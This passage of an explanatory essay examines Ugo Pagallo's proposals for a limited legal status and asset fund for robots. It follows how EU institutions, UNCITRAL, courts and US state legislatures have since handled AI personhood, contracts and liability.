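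| An AI that represents the bank | No, or partly | The AI, within limits set by the bank | No |
| An AI that runs a company owned by the bank | Partly, until the bank ends the arrangement | The AI, perhaps with a board that can cancel deals | No |
| An AI that runs a company with no owners | Yes, permanently | The AI alone | Yes |

The last arrangement comes from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that an algorithm will make all the company's decisions, and then withdraws. An American model statute lets such a company exist without members for only ninety days, but Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit in advance.

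Pagallo's first version of the digital peculium is most like the company owned by the bank. Kurki himself makes the comparison with the peculium, and says that such an AI would extend its owner's legal personhood rather than become a person. On the orthodox view, he says, it would be a person, because it would have duties distinct from its owner's and could decide whether to sue over a debt. So Pagallo's distinction holds up better under Kurki's theory than under Pagallo's own definition.

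This defence commits Kurki to saying that an ordinary company with a single owner is not a separate legal person either, although company law treats it as one.

Partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) in German law looks like a closer match for Pagallo's middle status. A person or group with this status has only the legal capacities that particular rules give it. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) traces the idea to the 1930s, when the Nazi regime used it to strip Jews of their rights. It survived in court decisions about unborn children and about companies that had been founded but not yet registered. An unregistered company is a better modern example for Pagallo than the EU, because it can enter into legal relations before it becomes a full legal person.

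The German legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer has proposed partial legal capacity for AI systems, which he sees as sophisticated servants. Lawmakers would add each capacity only when an AI needed it for its work. With full personhood, they would have to justify withholding any right, including workers' and constitutional rights.

Schirmer places his category halfway between person and thing. Mocanu thinks this category could amount to legal personhood with a smaller bundle of rights. She prefers the term "gradient", because it is hard to say how many rights make a bundle and because the kind of right matters as well as the number. An AI might then be a person only for some purposes, such as making contracts.

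Bertolini and Episcopo argue that something either can hold rights or can only be the object of someone else's rights, with no category in between. They still accept limited legal personality where it serves a practical purpose, such as keeping certain assets separate. They would therefore allow much of what Pagallo wants, but they would call it legal personality, a term he tries to avoid.

### What is left once the words are fixed?

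Some of the disagreement disappears when each side says how much legal personhood requires. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, distinguish a "singularist" view, on which one right or duty is enough, from a "cluster" view, which requires a large set of legal roles. A robot that owes a debt is therefore a person on the singularist view, but may not be one on the cluster view, even if it owes many.

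Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) offer a definition between these two in an earlier paper, *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*. They say that lawyers usually use "legal personality" to mean a general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, such as those from contracts or accidents. This definition divides Pagallo's middle status in two. A program whose deals bind only its principal is not a person, because it acquires nothing for itself, but a robot that holds money and owes its own debts looks very much like one, even if it has no right to life, liberty or free speech.

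Pagallo is therefore right that lawmakers could let robots make contracts without giving them human rights. But several of his opponents could agree with that and still object to the fund. A merchant with an unpaid bill can't tell from the name of the robot's status whether the owner can take money out of the fund, or whether anyone else has to pay once it is empty.

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor point out that under the Italian Civil Code a company can already tie part of its assets to a particular business, and an AI might carry out that business without any new legal status. They also consider setting up a separate company for each AI system, but warn that this could be expensive and inefficient as the number of systems grows.

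Bertolini and Episcopo note that unless a robot earns an income, a human or a company must supply its capital, so the cost may fall on the same party as under existing product liability rules. If the robot charges a fee, its users pay instead. Insurance or a cap on damages could spread or limit the losses in much the same way, so anyone who wants a special status for robots has to show that it would do this better.

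## What did he recommend, and what has the law done since?

Pagallo ended both of his 2018 papers with much the same advice. He said lawmakers should set aside full legal personhood for robots in the medium term, seriously consider new forms of accountability and liability, and test these through legal experiments.

### Waiting on full personhood

In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo discusses a 1992 essay by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Solum considered three objections to giving AI systems rights: they are not human, they lack something essential such as consciousness, and they ought to be property. He thought none of them ruled out AI personhood in advance. Pagallo accepts that nobody can exclude it on conceptual grounds, so he needs other reasons not to recommend it.

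Pagallo answers the "Front of Robotic Liberation" by saying that the robots of 2018 were not self-conscious, had no human-like intentions and could not suffer. He also expects that making robots persons would change what the law means by "person", and with it the meaning of dignity, constitutional rights and crimes of intent. Nobody knows where that would lead. He quotes Leibniz, who wrote that there is a limit to what a mind can grasp now but not to what it may grasp later. Lawmakers should therefore prepare to rethink consciousness and moral agency, without assuming that they know the answer.

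These reasons support delaying legal personhood for robots more than they support refusing it. Robots may one day be conscious, and Leibniz's warning counts as much against ruling personhood out permanently as against granting it early. The point about consciousness also does not weaken the comparison with companies, since Pagallo says lawmakers make companies persons for the sake of efficiency, financial transparency and accountability.

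The evidence on AI consciousness is still roughly as Pagallo described it, though people are less sure how long that will last. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, writes that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. If that estimate is right, Pagallo's medium term might not be very long.

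European institutions soon gave up on electronic persons, as Federico Gustavo Pizzetti describes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025). In May 2017, three months after Parliament's resolution, the EU's Economic and Social Committee opposed any legal status for robots because of the "moral hazard" it would create. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that existing persons could generally be held responsible for harm caused by even fully autonomous technologies. Where they could not, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of person.

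Parliament reversed its position in October 2020. It told the Commission that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" and that any new rules should start by making clear that these systems have none.

Symbolic appointments have continued since Pagallo compared Sophia's citizenship to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator. In September 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister of state. Pizzetti explains that Albanian ministers must be eligible for parliament, which requires them to be citizens and at least eighteen years old. Although one could argue that Diella must therefore be a citizen and a legal person, the prime minister, Edi Rama, formally keeps full political and legal responsibility for it, so in Pagallo's terms Diella is a source of responsibility for someone else.

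### Do American bans also block the middle status?

Some American states have barred AI personhood rather than wait, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. By June 2026, Rost counted at least nine states that had passed or introduced laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2, but the bill seems to have stalled. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, and in June the sponsor was talking about future versions of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

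None of the laws and bills that Rost counted has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. Rost suggests letting such bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring legislators to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either option would be closer to Pagallo's advice than a ban without an end date.

Whether these bans also rule out accountable agents depends on their wording. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other person, and forbade government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood in AI. A court might take the definition to mean the full set of rights and obligations that a human being or a company has. A robot with a small fund and a few debts would not have the full set, so the middle status could survive. But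 a court might instead decide that the ban covers each separate right or obligation.

On that stricter reading, the ban would hardly affect the first of Pagallo's two versions of the digital peculium, because the robot owes nothing. In the second, the robot alone owes the debt, and a strict court would refuse to recognise such an obligation.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill still pending in June 2026, is more explicit. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. A system's assets would belong to whoever was responsible for it, and the owner or user would answer for the harm it caused.

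This would clearly block the second version. The first might partly survive, because the fund already belongs to the owner, but Ohio would need another statute to cap the owner's liability. The bill tends instead to hold owners liable. For instance, it would let victims seek damages from a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying them, an arrangement close to the liability shield that Bryson and her co-authors warned about.

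The Ohio bill would also void the appointment of an AI system as a company director. Such a rule would have made little difference to Vital. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, reports that under Hong Kong law the program was never appointed to any position. The firm's managing partner later conceded that the firm had only treated Vital as a board member with observer status.

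The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Pagallo also wants to make sure someone answers for the harm, but he would use some of the legal devices that a bill like Ohio's would prohibit. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) proposes several statuses between tool and person, and treats the Idaho and Utah laws as reactions that show how few such statuses exist.

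### Contracts without a new status

Pagallo worded his second recommendation differently in the two papers. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* he asked lawmakers to consider new forms of accountability in contracts and business law. In *Apples, oranges, robots* he wrote of contracts and tort law, and gave a fund for self-driving cars as his example. He called this the reasonable part of Parliament's 2017 resolution. His position here is bolder than in his 2013 book, where he left many injuries to ordinary tort law.

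In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took the main international step on contracts by adopting a Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it and no human reviewed it. The model law again follows the robots-as-tools approach by treating what the system does as the act of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

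However, the model law addresses one of Pagallo's complaints. The other party cannot rely on a system's action if they knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it. Someone who bought the 50,000-euro machine for 50 euros would probably lose the deal. But the steel merchant could still demand the full price from the factory if he had no reason to suspect a mistake. UNCITRAL has corrected the rule on obvious errors without giving the program a legal status, and it has not capped the user's losses.

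Courts have also decided disputes without giving programs a legal status. In a 2020 case from Singapore, a trading program owned by a firm called B2C2 had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the Quoine exchange. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and decided that Quoine had no right to cancel. The programs in that case followed fixed rules. A programmer's state of mind might reveal very little about a program that has learned from thousands of deals, which is the kind that worries Pagallo.

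Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. Scholars disagree about whether that should change. Bellia, who had suggested giving programs capital, thought that a relationship with a program acting under actual authority would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent. Bayern argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to algorithms that behave unexpectedly. Kolt suggests that agency could be a matter of degree, and that the case for applying its rules grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. This would introduce part of Pagallo's middle status gradually, but it would not settle whose money a merchant could claim for an unpaid bill.

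### Who pays when a robot injures someone?

For physical harm, the EU rewrote its rules on defective products in a 2024 directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a defective AI system. It also addresses a question that Pagallo left open in 2018, whether a product can become defective by changing its own decision rules. Courts applying the directive must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

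The directive will also make it easier for victims to prove their case. Dešić (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood for AI* that it includes duties to disclose relevant evidence and lets courts presume causation in some situations. The cyclist hit by a delivery robot could benefit from these rules, but the steel merchant could not, because the directive compensates only human beings and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not losses from a bad deal.

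In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal matters to victims who have to prove that someone was careless, but much less to Pagallo's argument. As Pizzetti points out, the proposal contained no new kind of personhood and treated AI systems as products. Italy's 2025 AI statute also gives AI systems no independent legal standing.

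Parliament's 2020 resolution had come closer to Pagallo's fund. It proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems pay for harm even without fault, carry compulsory insurance, and owe at most two million euros when someone was killed or injured. This would have given victims a source of compensation and limited operators' losses without giving the machine legal status. The Commission did not take up the scheme, but it shows how lawmakers could get much of what Pagallo wants by regulating owners and operators.

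Chesterman makes a similar point about robots that have obligations but no rights. A robot can pay damages only if it has property. If the money came from a central fund, he thinks the arrangement would resemble compulsory insurance and the robot's legal personality would be "a mere formality". A fund tied to one robot would also limit its owner's losses, but a cap like Parliament's would do the same.

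### Proposals for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent match for Pagallo's middle status between person and thing is what Pizzetti calls "legal agentivity". Under it, the most advanced AI systems would still be products, but the law would recognise their ability to act in transactions. Pizzetti reserves personhood for human beings because of their dignity. He also argues that the law already uses statuses short of full personhood, for example to protect embryos and the bodies of the dead.

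Other writers have adopted Pagallo's legal devices without the legal status for AI. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* proposes giving an AI agent a budget rather than legal personhood. This modern peculium would combine existing English contract, property, trust and company law with technical limits on what the agent may do. The newsletter notes that a 2025 statute made it clearer that people can own digital assets but did not settle who is responsible when an AI transfers them.

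*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) focuses more on identification. Its scheme would tie every AI agent to an identified legal person, and other machines could check that this person existed without learning who it was. The people or companies responsible for the agent, rather than the agent itself, would be parties to the legal instrument that governs it. Machines could read and enforce part of that instrument. The scheme resembles the notice outside a Roman shop more than the peculium, because it is meant to let others find out whether someone with legal authority stands behind the agent.

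### Testing rules before adopting them

Pagallo bases his third recommendation on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules govern what people do, for example by requiring them to insure a car or pay for damage. Secondary rules set out how to recognise a valid primary rule, how to decide disputes, and how to make, amend or abolish primary rules. Pagallo focuses on this last kind, the rules of change. If nobody knows which primary rules suit robots, lawmakers can use the rules of change to try some out.

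In *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), Pagallo described a vicious circle in which strict liability discourages people from testing robots. Without tests, there is too little data on accidents and their costs to set insurance premiums or decide how much money a robot's fund should hold. He blamed Italy's very detailed drone regulations for this sort of deadlock. He later wrote that the only legal drone would be one switched off and cast in a block of concrete, adapting an old joke about computer security.

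Japan offered a way out. In November 2003 its Cabinet Office approved the first special zone for robots, covering the prefecture of Fukuoka and the city of Kitakyushu. In such a zone, or *tokku*, the authorities relax certain rules so that researchers can try robots among ordinary people. Pagallo lists the legal issues that the zones dealt with:

| Zone | Year | Area of law |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka | 2003 | Road traffic |
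| Kansai | 2005 | Radio |
| Kyoto | 2008 | Privacy |
| Tsukuba | 2011 | Safety governance and tax |
| Sagami | 2013 | Road traffic on highways |

These trials were useful to anyone who wanted to run a robot in the street, but none of those listed tested a robot's legal status or a fund to pay its debts. Pagallo wanted to use the zones as a model for testing such questions too.

Pagallo's American model is competition among the states. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a single state could try out a policy without putting the rest of the country at risk. Nevada authorised driverless cars on public roads in June 2011. By 2016 seven states had passed laws on them, and by February 2018, 21 states and the District of Columbia had done so.

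Pagallo concedes that this method has limits. A manufacturer that sells everywhere may design for the strictest state, and regulators may adopt incompatible rules. Competition is also provisional, because its purpose is to help lawmakers find a common rule. The House of Representatives passed a federal bill on self-driving cars in September 2017, but the Senate never did.

At least one state, Tennessee, touched on legal status. Its 2017 law treats the automated driving system as the driver for some questions of liability when the system is fully engaged and properly used. But the system has no money of its own, so a person or company still has to pay. Rost also found a pending bill against AI personhood in Tennessee, among other states.

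The personhood bills show another weakness in relying on the states. Rost found that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri used the same list of eleven prohibited categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. Legislators who copy one another's bans learn little from the results, and banning a legal status produces no data on how it would have worked.

The nearest European counterpart is the regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed this year moved it to 2 August 2027. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

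That last rule is sensible, but it prevents an ordinary sandbox from testing the digital peculium. A proper trial would have to limit the owner's liability to the fund and any insurance, at least for a time and for certain kinds of deal. Counterparties would need to know about the limit and be free to refuse the deal. Researchers could then record how often the fund ran out, how much merchants lost, and whether they raised their prices. To learn whether the fund adds anything, they would also have to compare it with ordinary insurance and a cap on damages.

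Company law has come a little closer to testing a legal status for AI. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets the members of a limited liability company entrust its management to a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. The company is still the legal person, not the program.

### Pagallo's later work

Pagallo has remained interested in flexible rules since 2018. In 2019 he wrote a paper with Pompeu Casanovas and Robert Madelin on a "middle-out approach" to governing data and AI, which lies between legislation from above and self-regulation from below. The legal status of robots is no longer the main topic there.

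With Woodrow Barfield and Yueh-Hsuan Weng, who had studied Japan's special zones, he also edited a handbook on the law of human-robot interaction that includes the other side of the argument, in a chapter by Chesterman on the "android fallacy". Chesterman (2026) draws on that chapter in a newer one on how superintelligence might affect the idea of legal personality. He suggests that personality may then depend less on how sophisticated the machines are than on whether humanity can preserve its own "moral and institutional sovereignty". Pagallo's 2018 advice was for a nearer future, in which people still decide which machines may trade and who pays their debts.
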